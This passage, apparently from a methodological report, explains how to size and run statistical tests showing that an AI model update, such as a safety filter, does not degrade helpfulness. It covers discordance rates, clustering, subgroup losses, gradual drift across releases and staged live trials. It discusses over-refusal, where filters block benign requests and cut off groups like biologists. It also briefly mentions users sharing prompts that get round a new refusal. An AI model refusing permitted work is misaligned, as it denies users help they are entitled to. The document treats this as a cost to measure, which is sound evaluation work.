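Singh used the same formula to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs to show that a compressed model is as good as its original. The discordance rates came from the 1,707 pairings of model and task described earlier. The table gives some of the results for a 2-point margin, assuming no true difference between the models.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Questions needed at the median | Questions needed at the 75th percentile |
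|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,035 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 |
| All pairings | 12.0% | 1,855 | 3,478 |

GPQA needs about a third as many questions as MMLU, even though it is harder, with a median baseline accuracy of 37% compared with 49% for MMLU. A test may also need to be large even when the difference in scores is small. Across all the pairings, the median discordance rate was 5.4 times the median net difference of 2.2 points.

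About 71% of the pairings had too little data either to show equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference.

When there is no true difference, these numbers give an equivalence test only about 60% power, not the 80% Singh states. An update can fail an equivalence test by looking either too much worse or too much better, and each failure has a 20% chance. Raising the power to 80% requires cutting each chance to 10%, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282 and testing about 39% more questions. The 1,855 in the bottom row becomes about 2,570. The table is correct as it stands for a non-inferiority test, which has 80% power because an update can fail it only by looking too much worse.

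### Detecting a loss and ruling one out

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) develops a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect whether making a model cheaper to run has damaged it. If the two models are equally good, the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the chance of at least *b* heads.

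With enough questions, this test can detect very small losses. Storing part of Llama 3.3 70B's working memory at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. The same change reduced the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.00002. The evidence for the 0.29-point loss is weaker than its p-value suggests, because Kübler and colleagues ran three tests on each model and flagged the model if any one was significant. A simple correction for this would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.075.

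Both models would nevertheless pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. The published standard errors give a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss of about 0.5 points for the larger model and 1.1 for the smaller. A developer who has decided that users can tolerate a 2-point loss would release both models, although an engineer looking for a bug in supposedly harmless software would want to know about either loss.

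Both tests can also be inconclusive. With the same 1,855 requests, 12% discordance and a true loss of 1 point, the one-sided McNemar test will detect a loss about 34% of the time, and the non-inferiority test will rule out a 2-point loss about 34% of the time. In the remaining 31% or so of cases, the developer can show neither that the update did harm nor that the harm is acceptable.

The coin-toss calculation does not carry over directly to non-inferiority, because the expected share of losses among disagreements can then depend on the discordance rate. If the versions are equally good, half of the disagreements are losses at any discordance rate. If the update truly loses 2 points, losses make up 7 in 12 disagreements at 12% discordance but 3 in 4 at 4%. The analyst therefore has to estimate the discordance rate from the data first.

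Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since those add cost without helping to detect a loss. In a non-inferiority test, the developer would then have to rescale the margin. If half of the requests always get the same score from both models, removing them turns a 2-point loss into a 4-point loss on the rest. With a 4-point margin, the developer needs about 930 requests instead of 1,855. If the margin stayed at 2 points, the trimmed test would need about 3,700 requests and would be twice as strict as intended.

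Trimming the test is risky even with the right margin, because the updated model may refuse requests that the baseline always handled. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half of a large benchmark because the original model had answered those questions the same way ten times. This also removed about 14% of the disagreements between the original model and a 4-bit compressed version. Trimming a safety evaluation could remove many more disagreements, and most would be cases where the updated model did worse.

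### Measuring discordance in a pilot

Discordance rates from compression studies may be too low for a retrained model, because compression is meant to reproduce the original model's answers, whereas retraining is meant to change some of them.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared old and new versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Each version answered every question ten times so that real changes could be separated from random variation. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but while 15.3% of the questions reliably improved, 12.7% reliably got worse. The average size of these changes implies that a test with one answer per question would have had a discordance rate of at least 22%. Cacioli also ran such a test on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 329 of 1,997 questions changed between right and wrong.

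The next table uses the formula to show what such differences mean for a 2-point margin with no true loss.

| Change | Discordance rate | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model run twice with random sampling off (Kübler and colleagues) | 1.3% | 200 |
| Newer compressed models, median (Singh) | 4.8% | 740 |
| Older compressed models, median (Singh) | 13.7% | 2,120 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (Cacioli) | 16.5% | 2,550 |
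| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 (Cacioli) | At least 22% | At least 3,400 |

Two updates to small models, neither focused on safety, are too little evidence to predict how many answers an update to a commercial chatbot will change. Light safety training might change far fewer answers than the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 did. But if a developer sized its test using the 4.8% from newer compressed models, and its update changed as large a share of answers as Qwen's did, the test would include less than a quarter of the requests it needed.

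The developer can run a pilot to estimate how often the two versions disagree. Both versions receive a few hundred requests that will not be part of the main test, and the developer counts the disagreements. Until then, the developer can use a rule of thumb for a first estimate of the number of requests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variance of a paired difference was close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. At an 80% success rate this is 0.16, which gives about 2,470 requests.

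The pilot should use the same settings as the product, including any random sampling. Kübler and colleagues found 1.3% disagreement between reruns with sampling off, but about 20% on one benchmark with a modest amount of sampling. The pilot also has to use the same grading as the main test. Singh found that changing the program that extracts the final answer raised one small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though the model's output was the same.

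A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the discordance rate. If 24 of 200 requests show a disagreement, the estimate is 12%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The test could therefore need anywhere from 1,160 to 2,550 requests, and it is safer to plan for the upper end. Alternatively, the developer can start with 1,855, the number required at 12%, and check the discordance rate partway through. The formula uses only *b* + *c*, so the software can report the total number of disagreements without revealing which version is ahead. This prevents anyone from using the check to stop the test when the results look favorable.

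### Requests from the same user or topic

The formula assumes that every request is drawn independently from traffic. This assumption fails if the sample contains many requests from the same people and the update affects each person's requests in a similar way. For example, a new filter might block half of a pharmacist's requests and none of a web designer's. Statisticians call each group of related requests a cluster.

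*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect. The developer multiplies the number of requests by

1 + ρ × (average cluster size − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. In a paired comparison, those are the scores of 1, −1 and 0 for losses, gains and agreements. A user who always asks difficult questions does not raise ρ if both versions fail on them.

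With ρ = 0.1 and five requests from each user, the multiplier is 1.4, so the 1,855 requests become about 2,600 from 520 users. With fifty requests from each user, the multiplier is 5.9 and the test needs about 10,900 requests. The test therefore needs far fewer requests if they come from more users. A random sample of 2,000 requests from a product with millions of users will rarely include anyone twice. Repeated users are mainly a problem with volunteer panels and with tests that score several messages from each conversation.

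Hong and colleagues' method does not require an estimate of ρ. Applied to a net loss, it subtracts each cluster's gains from its losses, then subtracts the net loss expected in that cluster at the overall rate. The standard error is found by squaring these differences, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by the total number of requests. In their simulations of strongly correlated clusters, ordinary 95% intervals often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, while intervals that allowed for clustering contained it close to 95% of the time. They also checked a sample-size formula that uses the variance from a pilot. For one non-inferiority test, the formula gave 72 clusters of 100 observations for 80% power, and the simulated power was 80.2%.

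*GYROval* puts the usual minimum for this method at about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) deals with benchmarks whose questions come from only 2 to 10 sources. If a stratum has only one source, the sample gives no estimate of the variance between sources, so the paper takes it from earlier results.

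Whether topics count as clusters depends on how the developer chose the requests. The stratified sample described earlier covers every topic and draws requests at random within each, so its topics are not clusters. If a team instead picks 20 topics and writes 50 prompts on each, the topics are clusters, and the analysis has to allow for the fact that the team could have picked different ones.

Treating questions as clustered rather than independent can change whether a test appears large enough. Kotawala checked whether MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, was large enough to separate its ten best models, comparing each with the next in the ranking. It was too small for 4 of the 9 comparisons when questions were treated as independent, and for 6 when they were clustered by the benchmark's 14 subjects.

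### Several answers to each request

Wang separates the randomness in each version's answers from the variation between questions and finds that the randomness is usually larger in paired comparisons. Asking each version the same question several times and averaging the scores reduces this randomness.

In the earlier examples, the two versions disagreed on 12% of requests, and two runs of the baseline disagreed on 8%. If the updated version is as random as the baseline, randomness in the answers contributes 0.08 of the total variance of 0.12, and real differences between requests contribute the other 0.04. With *k* answers from each version, the variance per request is 0.04 + 0.08/*k*.

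| Answers from each version | Variance per request | Requests needed | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1,855 | 3,710 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 930 | 7,420 |

Repeating each request halves the number of requests needed here but doubles the grading. This is worthwhile when requests are scarce or take a lot of work to prepare, for instance if someone has to write a checklist for each one, and when a program can grade the answers. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging over repeated answers reduces the smallest significant difference between two typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

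*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a programming benchmark, where the correlation between repeated answers to the same task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Even at 0.59, four answers to one task give only as much information as about 1.4 separate tasks. But those correlations are for a single model's score, which varies largely because some tasks are harder than others. A paired comparison removes most of that variation, and the equivalent correlation in the example above is 0.33.

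The analyst must average each version's scores on each request before calculating the standard error. Suppose a developer collects four answers from each version on 464 requests and treats them as 1,856 separate requests. The calculated standard error is then 0.8 points instead of the correct 1.1. If the true loss equals the 2-point margin, this error raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to about 12%.

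### Small samples and zero losses

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions. In a paired comparison, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of requests, and at 1% discordance, 500 requests yield only about five disagreements.

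When a test finds very few disagreements between the versions, the usual standard error can be far too small. If a developer tests 100 requests and finds no losses and no gains, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the versions identical. Suppose the update actually loses 2.5% of requests and gains 0.5%, so that it should fail with a 2-point margin. A test of 100 requests will find no losses about 8% of the time, and the update will then pass.

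There is a simple way to handle a count of zero. If the true rate of losses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No losses in 100 requests rules out a loss rate above about 3%, and no losses in 1,000 rules out a rate above 0.3%. The same limits apply to the net loss, because gains can only reduce it. If the developer finds one loss, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3.

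The rule is little use for a retrained model with 12% discordance, which will almost never get through 150 requests without a loss. It suits an added filter better. If the weights and instructions stay the same, the developer can generate each answer once and score it with and without the filter, which removes the noise between reruns. Suppose the filter blocks 0.8% of requests that the product would otherwise have handled. With fresh answers for each version, the discordance would be about 8.7% and a 2-point margin would need about 3,700 requests. With shared answers, the discordance is 0.8%. The normal formula gives about 340 requests, but fewer than three losses would be expected in that sample, and the power by exact calculation would be below 50%. About 600 requests would raise it to roughly 80%.

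Exact counts also help with a separate limit on over-refusal. Suppose the old and updated versions each refuse one benign request in 10,000, but never the same request, and the developer will accept at most 5 more refusals per 10,000. The developer could test 12,600 benign requests and pass the update if it refuses no more than two that the old version answered. An update that left the refusal rate unchanged would pass about 87% of the time.

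## Several measures, small groups and successive releases

The sample sizes given so far are for a single test, which compares two versions on one measure averaged over all users. Developers usually need more comparisons. They may track refusals as well as usable answers, want to know how an update affects nurses or Welsh speakers, and plan to release another update next month.

### When every measure must pass

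A developer that releases an update only if it is non-inferior on all eight measures, each tested at the 5% level, does not need to correct for multiple tests. If the update is too much worse on any one measure, it can be released only if the test of that measure passes it by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, however it does on the other seven.

Requiring an update to pass on every measure reduces statistical power. Drug regulators call measures that must all succeed co-primary endpoints, and the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of two independent endpoints with 80% power each, which both succeed only 64% of the time. Eight independent measures with 80% power each would all succeed only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so a developer would hold back about five out of six harmless updates. To get 80% power overall, each test needs about 97% power.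 With a 2-point margin, 12% discordance and no true loss, each test would then need about 3,800 requests instead of 1,855.

Real measures overlap, because a refusal also counts as an unusable answer. The chance that all eight pass is therefore usually between 17% and 80%.

A developer could recover the lost power by relaxing the level of each test, but this would raise the chance of a false pass when an update is unacceptable on only one measure. Two tests at the 5% level are stricter than necessary only when an update is unacceptable on both measures and the measures are independent, in which case both tests wrongly pass it 0.25% of the time. The FDA rejects even a small increase in the level, from 5% to 6% or 7%, and advises caution about using more than two co-primary endpoints. A developer could follow this advice by letting only two measures, usable answers and over-refusal, block a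 release.

### When one pass is enough

If an update is unacceptable on all eight measures, and the tests are independent with a 5% chance each of wrongly passing it, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Developers who run eight evaluations and build the announcement around the one that went well are in effect treating one pass as enough, even though few would openly adopt that rule.

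The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the eight has to pass at 0.625%. The Holm procedure is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/8, the next with 5%/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

Testing the measures in a fixed order avoids the correction. The developer lists them in advance, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59, so the second doesn't count even though its p-value is 0.001. For a safety update, the developer could test usable answers for non-inferiority, then over-refusal, and then blind preference. The release would depend on the first two, and the third would determine only whether the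 developer may also say that users like the answers as much as before.

### What a composite score can hide

Another way to avoid multiple tests is to combine the measures into one score. Suppose a composite gives 70% of the weight to the share of requests the model answers and 30% to a style rating out of 100. An update cuts the share answered from 97% to 94% and raises the style rating from 70 to 77. The composite stays at 88.9 because the better style rating offsets the three more requests in every hundred that go unanswered.

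The FDA's guidance warns of the same problem in heart trials, which often combine deaths, strokes and heart attacks into one measure. A drug could make the most serious outcome more common and still improve the combined result by preventing milder ones. The FDA therefore asks for separate results for each outcome.

The share of usable answers, the primary measure suggested earlier, is a safer way to combine measures. An answer counts as usable only if it meets every requirement, so good style can't make up for a missing dose or a refusal. But a gain on one person's request can still offset a loss on another's.

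### Losses concentrated in a small group

Suppose a new filter blocks every request from a group that sends 1.5% of traffic and changes nothing else. The filter lowers the overall success rate by at most 1.5 points, so the update meets a 2-point margin. If the baseline succeeded on 80% of the group's requests, the loss is 1.2 points, and a test that scores the same answers to about 1,200 requests with and without the filter will pass the update roughly four times out of five. That pass would be correct, since the average loss is below the margin. But in a product that handles a million requests a day, 12,000 daily requests that used to succeed would now fail, all from that group. Fable 5's biology filter puts biologists who use the model at risk of this kind of loss.

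If only one group is affected, the largest loss the overall margin allows in that group is the margin divided by the group's share of traffic. The table compares this with the smallest loss that a random sample of 1,855 requests could rule out in the same group, assuming 12% discordance and no observed loss.

| Group's share of traffic | Loss in the group that a 2-point overall margin allows | Requests from the group in the sample | Smallest loss the sample can rule out in the group |
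|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Everything | 28 | 10.8 points |
| 5% | 40 points | 93 | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 186 | 4.2 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 928 | 1.9 points |

An overall margin therefore gives small groups almost no protection.

### Choosing groups and their margins

How the update works is the best guide to which groups to test. A biology filter may block pharmacists, nurses and students revising for exams. A classifier trained mostly on English may misclassify requests in Tagalog or Yoruba. New instructions about mental health will change what the model tells people in distress. Vulnerable users deserve a separate test even if they send few requests, because someone who describes an abusive partner and gets a refusal may not ask again.

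Developers seldom know a user's profession, and guessing at users' illnesses would invade their privacy. It is usually better to group requests than users, such as all questions about drug doses written in clinical shorthand. Where the person matters more than the topic, the developer can recruit a panel, for example of nurses or Yoruba speakers.

The developer has to choose which groups to compare before seeing the results. If it looks through forty groups that the update didn't affect, about two will show a significant loss at the 5% level by chance. Looking at groups outside the original list is still worthwhile, since nobody can predict every side effect, but a loss found this way has to be confirmed on fresh requests from that group before it counts as a finding.

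Each group on the list then needs its own margin. A group margin can reasonably be wider than the overall one, because a 5-point loss for one group does less total damage than the same loss for everyone. But the developer should base it on how much loss the group can tolerate. It would be hard to justify a wide margin for people in crisis just because they are expensive to sample.

Setting a margin for each group makes the test much larger. At 12% discordance, ruling out a 5-point loss in one unaffected group takes about 300 requests for 80% power. If ten independent groups must all pass, a harmless update would pass only 11% of the time with 300 requests from each. Raising that to 80% takes about 640 requests from each, or 6,400 in total. It therefore makes sense to set binding margins for a few groups and report results for the rest without a pass or fail.

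### Groups too small to test

Some groups will not supply 640 requests. The developer can collect them over several months, or merge similar groups, such as pharmacists and nurses, provided it does so before seeing the results.

Testing a new filter takes less work, because counting blocks requires no grading. A developer can run the filter over ten million logged requests, and even a group that sends one request in 10,000 will supply a thousand of them. For this purpose, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to someone else. These changes show which requests to inspect, though a change is not necessarily a fault. The statistic misses answers that got worse without becoming refusals, so *RADE* recommends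 scoring correctness as well.

Partial pooling is a way to get more out of small samples. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group has less data. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = *w* × group's own loss + (1 − *w*) × overall loss, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of the true losses across groups. The analyst estimates τ from all the groups together.

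Suppose the overall loss is 1 point and τ is 2 points. In a small group of 100 requests, the update lost ten and gained three. The group's own loss is 7 points with a standard error of 3.5, so *w* is about 0.24 and the pooled estimate is 2.5 points. If this group resembles the others, 2.5 is a better guess than 7, because much of the 7-point loss is probably due to chance.

Partial pooling can mislead when a filter hits one group, because that group no longer resembles the others. If the update had lost 40 of the 100 requests and gained none, the same formula would estimate a loss of 6.6 points, although the observed loss would be 40 points. Partial pooling also does not guarantee that each group's chance of a false pass stays below 5%. The developer can use it to decide which groups to investigate first, but should not use it to clear a group whose own result is bad. If a group is too small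 for any of these methods, someone who knows the subject can read every request that the update lost, and the developer should then report the group as untested.

### How small losses add up

A series of releases can hide a loss, just as an average over users can. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each of which lowers the true success rate by 0.8 points, and tests each one against the previous version with a 2-point margin. With 10,000 requests per test and 12% discordance, each update has about a 97% chance of passing, and all ten will pass about 70% of the time. Each pass is correct because the loss is within the margin, but after ten updates the success rate has fallen from 80% to 72%, a loss the developer would have rejected in a single update.

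Drug researchers call this bio-creep. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A but passes a non-inferiority trial against it, and drug C then passes against drug B, a long enough series of such trials could end with a drug that barely works.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies bio-creep in software that diagnoses disease. The FDA had proposed letting companies update such software without a new review each time if they followed a procedure agreed in advance, but it had not specified the procedure. Feng and colleagues simulated six possible procedures. The software classified patients as ill or healthy, and the researchers measured its accuracy separately for ill patients and healthy ones. They counted an update as acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better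 on at least one.

In one simulation, the company kept proposing updates that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the measures each time. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over the two measures and over 50 runs.

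| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 79% | 70% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71% |
| Test against the latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Test against the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Test against every approved version, with a limit on bad approvals (BAC) | 78% | 80% |
| The same, with more room for error after a proven improvement (BABR) | 78% | 80% |

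Testing only against the latest version, as most developers would, let accuracy fall by 7 points over about nine approved updates. Testing only against the first version prevented that decline but failed in the other simulation. There, the first version was so poor that almost any later version could beat it, so the policy kept approving updates that lost earlier gains.

The two stricter policies avoided both problems. The BAC ("bad approval count") policy kept the expected number of bad approvals in any recent window of 15 rounds below 0.2, but it approves good updates more slowly. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, accuracy averaged 75% over the whole run under BAC and 77% when the company tested only against the latest version.

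These are simulations of a simple yes-or-no task, and Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to provoke bio-creep. An earlier study, *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010), found less cause for concern in simulated chains of eleven drug trials. When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6% of chains ever approved a practically useless drug, and in many settings none did.

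The difference seems to depend largely on the quality of the new drugs being proposed. In one of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's settings, the share of patients who could benefit was shrinking, but the new drugs came from a pool of constant quality, and no chain approved a useless drug. When the new drugs were instead slightly worse on average than the standard drug at the time, 23% of chains approved a useless one. Safety updates probably resemble the second case, because each one starts from the version before it, and any side effect on helpfulness is more likely to be a small loss than a small gain.

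A conventional margin won't filter out these small losses because it is meant to stop only large ones. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials to simulate which treatments would pass. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, 56% of those that passed the median trial would still be worse. The exact 56% figure depends on the assumed 69%.

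### A frozen reference and a loss budget

The most direct remedy is to keep an old version unchanged and test every update against both it and the current version. The developer has to keep the whole old product, including its instructions, filters and fallback model.

The developer then sets a loss budget, the largest total loss it will accept relative to the reference. Suppose the budget is 3 points, and each update must also stay within 2 points of the version it replaces. In the series of 0.8-point losses, the first three updates add up to 2.4 points. The fourth would bring the total to 3.2, so it would fail the test against the reference at least 95% of the time.

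As the total loss approaches the budget, the developer needs more requests to show that it is still within the limit. If the true total is 2.4 points, showing with 80% power that it is below 3 takes about 20,600 requests at 12% discordance. The developer will often have to recover some helpfulness before the third update can pass, which is a reasonable requirement.

Adding up the losses measured in each release test also accumulates their errors. If each test has a standard error of 0.35 points, the sum of ten has a standard error of 1.1 points. Comparing the tenth update directly with the reference on 10,000 requests would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, even if the discordance rate had doubled to 24% because the versions had become more different.

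To prevent later updates from undoing an improvement, the developer should adopt a new reference whenever a version proves superior to the old one. If one update gains 5 points and the next ten lose 0.8 each, the product ends up only 3 points below the original reference, although it is 8 points below its best version. The developer should never replace the reference with a worse version just because that version passed a non-inferiority test.

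A periodic superiority test is stricter still. The developer has to show, for example once a year, that the current version is better than the reference from a year before. A version that is only as good as that reference does not pass, so the developer can't satisfy the rule while the model gets slowly worse. At 12% discordance, 1,855 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. The FDA allows a trial to test one endpoint for non-inferiority and then for superiority without correcting for multiple tests, so the yearly test can use the same data as that release's test against the reference.

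If a model failed the yearly test, the developer would owe its users improvements in helpfulness, but the failure would not be a reason to remove the safety measures. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar for medical software, with automatic rules for routine updates and a full expert review every couple of years.

### When the old version retires or the requests change

A frozen reference can't be kept forever, because old versions take up hardware and the tools they call get replaced. Before retiring a reference, the developer should run it alongside its successor on a large sample of current requests. The developer can then add the loss measured between the two to any loss later measured against the successor, although each added comparison increases the uncertainty. If both comparisons have a standard error of 0.35 points, the total has a standard error of about 0.5. *A victim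 of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends a similar safeguard, basing margins partly on the original drug's own placebo trials.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position because they don't control the reference model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that companies may retire or change a model without notice, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce. Even a dated version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect under study was strong in May and exactly zero in every June run. The paper attributes the change to a silent update. This is an inference from one small case, but still a good reason to rerun a few old requests on a hosted reference model before relying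 on it.

If the developer saves the reference's old answers, it has to grade them again whenever it upgrades its model judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all five changes of judge version made the grading harsher or more lenient, and the direction and size of the shift varied, even within one company's models.

Changes in what people ask are harder to deal with. An old model was trained before this year's tax rules or the latest version of a programming library existed, so it fails more and more of today's requests. As a reference, it becomes easier to beat over time, and an update could pass against it while handling ordinary questions worse than the reference did when it was new. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. The fixed set shows whether the product has become worse at what it used to do, as long as the developer keeps that set out of training,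 and the fresh set shows how well the product serves people now. If an update passes on the fresh set but fails on the fixed one, the developer should check whether users still send the kinds of request it now handles worse.

No approval rule solves this completely. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change from month to month, even BAC failed, finishing at 63% accuracy when the first version, left unchanged, would have finished at 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that becomes more cautious when recent performance has been unstable and can have the software decline to make a prediction. Declining is a sensible precaution for a diagnostic tool when a doctor is available. For a chatbot, it would mean more refusals, which are part of the loss in helpfulness that the developer is trying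 to limit.

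## Testing on live users before full release

An offline test can show how an updated version answers past requests, but not how people will behave once they have it. They may rephrase a refused question, avoid a subject or stop using the product. To find that out, the developer has to give the updated version to real users. A staged release starts with very few of them, so that a bad update reaches few people before someone notices.

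### The stages of a release

The first stage is a shadow run. The product sends a copy of each live request to the updated version, but users see only the baseline's answers. This reveals crashes, slow responses and filters that block requests more often than they did in testing. The developer has to switch off any tools that let the updated version act on the world, because it might repeat an action the baseline has already taken, such as booking a train ticket. A shadow run can't measure how users react to the update, since they don't see its answers.

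The developer next runs a small randomised trial, which technology companies call an A/B test. It picks users at random, gives half of them the updated version and compares the two groups. If the updated version passes, the developer gives it to more users in steps, mainly to find rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would appear for about two people in a group of 20,000, but for about 50 once half a million people have the update.

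A plan for a product with ten million users might look like this.

| Stage | Who gets the updated version | Length | What the developer looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | 3 days | Crashes, delays, blocked requests |
| Small trial | 20,000 users, against 20,000 on the baseline | 2 weeks | Whether the loss is within the margin |
| Wider exposure | 5% of users, then 25% | 1 week each | Rare faults, complaints |
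| Full release | Everyone except 1% | 3 months | Effects that build up slowly |

The plan also needs a rollback rule, written before the first user gets the update. For example:

*Return everyone to the baseline if a daily check shows a loss of usable answers greater than the margin, if the filter blocks more than 2% of benign requests, or if two reviewers confirm a serious fault that users have reported. The engineer on duty can do this without asking the product team.*

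Without such a rule, the people who built the update will usually find a reason to delay rolling it back. But rolling back a safety update also brings back the harm it prevented. The rule can therefore allow a partial rollback, such as keeping a new filter for the most dangerous requests and removing it for the rest. The 1% of users who stay on the baseline also lack the update's protection, so if the update fixes a serious vulnerability, the developer may have to give up this comparison group.

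### Assigning users and keeping the arms apart

The developer should randomise by user, so that each person keeps the same version throughout the trial. If it randomised by request, one conversation could switch between versions, and a refusal by the updated version would affect what the user then asked the baseline. If the user then gave up, the developer could not tell which version was the cause.

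Even with randomisation by user, one arm can contaminate the other. Couples share accounts, and some people have a work account in one arm and a personal account in the other. A chatbot with a memory may carry over notes that the other version wrote. Colleagues swap prompts that get round a new refusal. Most contamination makes the arms more alike, which makes a worse update more likely to pass. For business customers, assigning whole workplaces to one arm is safer, although the analysis then has to treat each workplace as a cluster.

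Other experiments can also interfere. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which followed complaints in spring 2026, reports that two unrelated experiments made one bug hard to reproduce. The company promises gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

Users who leave are a more serious problem, because they are often the ones the update failed. Suppose 10% of requests are about health. The baseline succeeds on 72% of those and 92% of the rest, or 90% overall. The update lowers success on health requests to 60%, which lowers the overall rate by 1.2 points, to 88.8%. If half of the people who ask about health give up after the first day, health shrinks to about 5% of the remaining requests, and the updated version's success rate from then on is 90.3%. This is slightly higher than the baseline's rate, but only because many of the users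 with the lowest success rate have left.

To avoid this, the developer can score one conversation per user, such as the first after assignment, before anyone has had time to drop out. It should also compare the number of users in each arm. Suppose it assigned equal numbers, but the logs contain 11,100 users on the baseline and 10,700 on the updated version. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Experimenters call such a gap a sample ratio mismatch. The developer should not trust the other results until it knows why users are missing.

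A novelty effect can distort the results from first conversations. People play with a new version, or like it because it is new, and the effect fades. The new version can also do worse at first with users who have spent months learning which prompts suit the baseline. The developer can score a second conversation from later in the trial and check whether the difference between the arms is growing or shrinking. Users who have left by then still count in the first comparison.

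### How many users the trial needs

Each user gets only one version, so the sample-size formula needs the unpaired variance, 2*p*(1 − *p*), in place of the discordance rate (*p* is the success rate):

users per arm = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (margin − true loss)².

With a 90% success rate, a 1-point margin and no true loss, the test needs about 11,100 independent users in each arm (6.18 × 0.18 / 0.01²), with one outcome from each. If the update actually lowers the success rate by half a point, the test needs about 44,500 per arm.

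A large product has enough users for this test, but grading is the bottleneck. At five minutes each, 22,200 conversations would take people about 1,850 hours to grade. A model judge can do most of the grading, with people grading a random subsample to correct for the judge's errors, as in an offline test.

Scoring several conversations per user reduces the number of users needed, but not the number of conversations to grade. Outcomes from the same user tend to be alike, because some people always ask hard questions, and these differences between users don't cancel out unless the comparison is paired. If the correlation between outcomes from the same user is 0.2 and the developer scores ten conversations from each, the trial needs about 3,100 users and 31,000 conversations per arm. If the developer instead took 11,100 conversations from 1,110 users and analysed them as independent, the chance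 of a false pass would rise from 5% to about 16%.

### Protecting several measures at once

Online experimenters were using non-inferiority tests before AI developers had much reason to. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the music-streaming company Spotify uses to decide whether to release a change. Spotify ships only if all of these hold:

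1. At least one success metric, something the change should improve, is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric, something the change must not damage, passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment itself fails, including the check for a sample ratio mismatch.

If a team wants people to play more music, for instance, the success metric is minutes of music played, and minutes of podcasts played might be a guardrail. For a safety update, the success metric would be a reduction in harm, and the guardrails would be usable answers and over-refusal.

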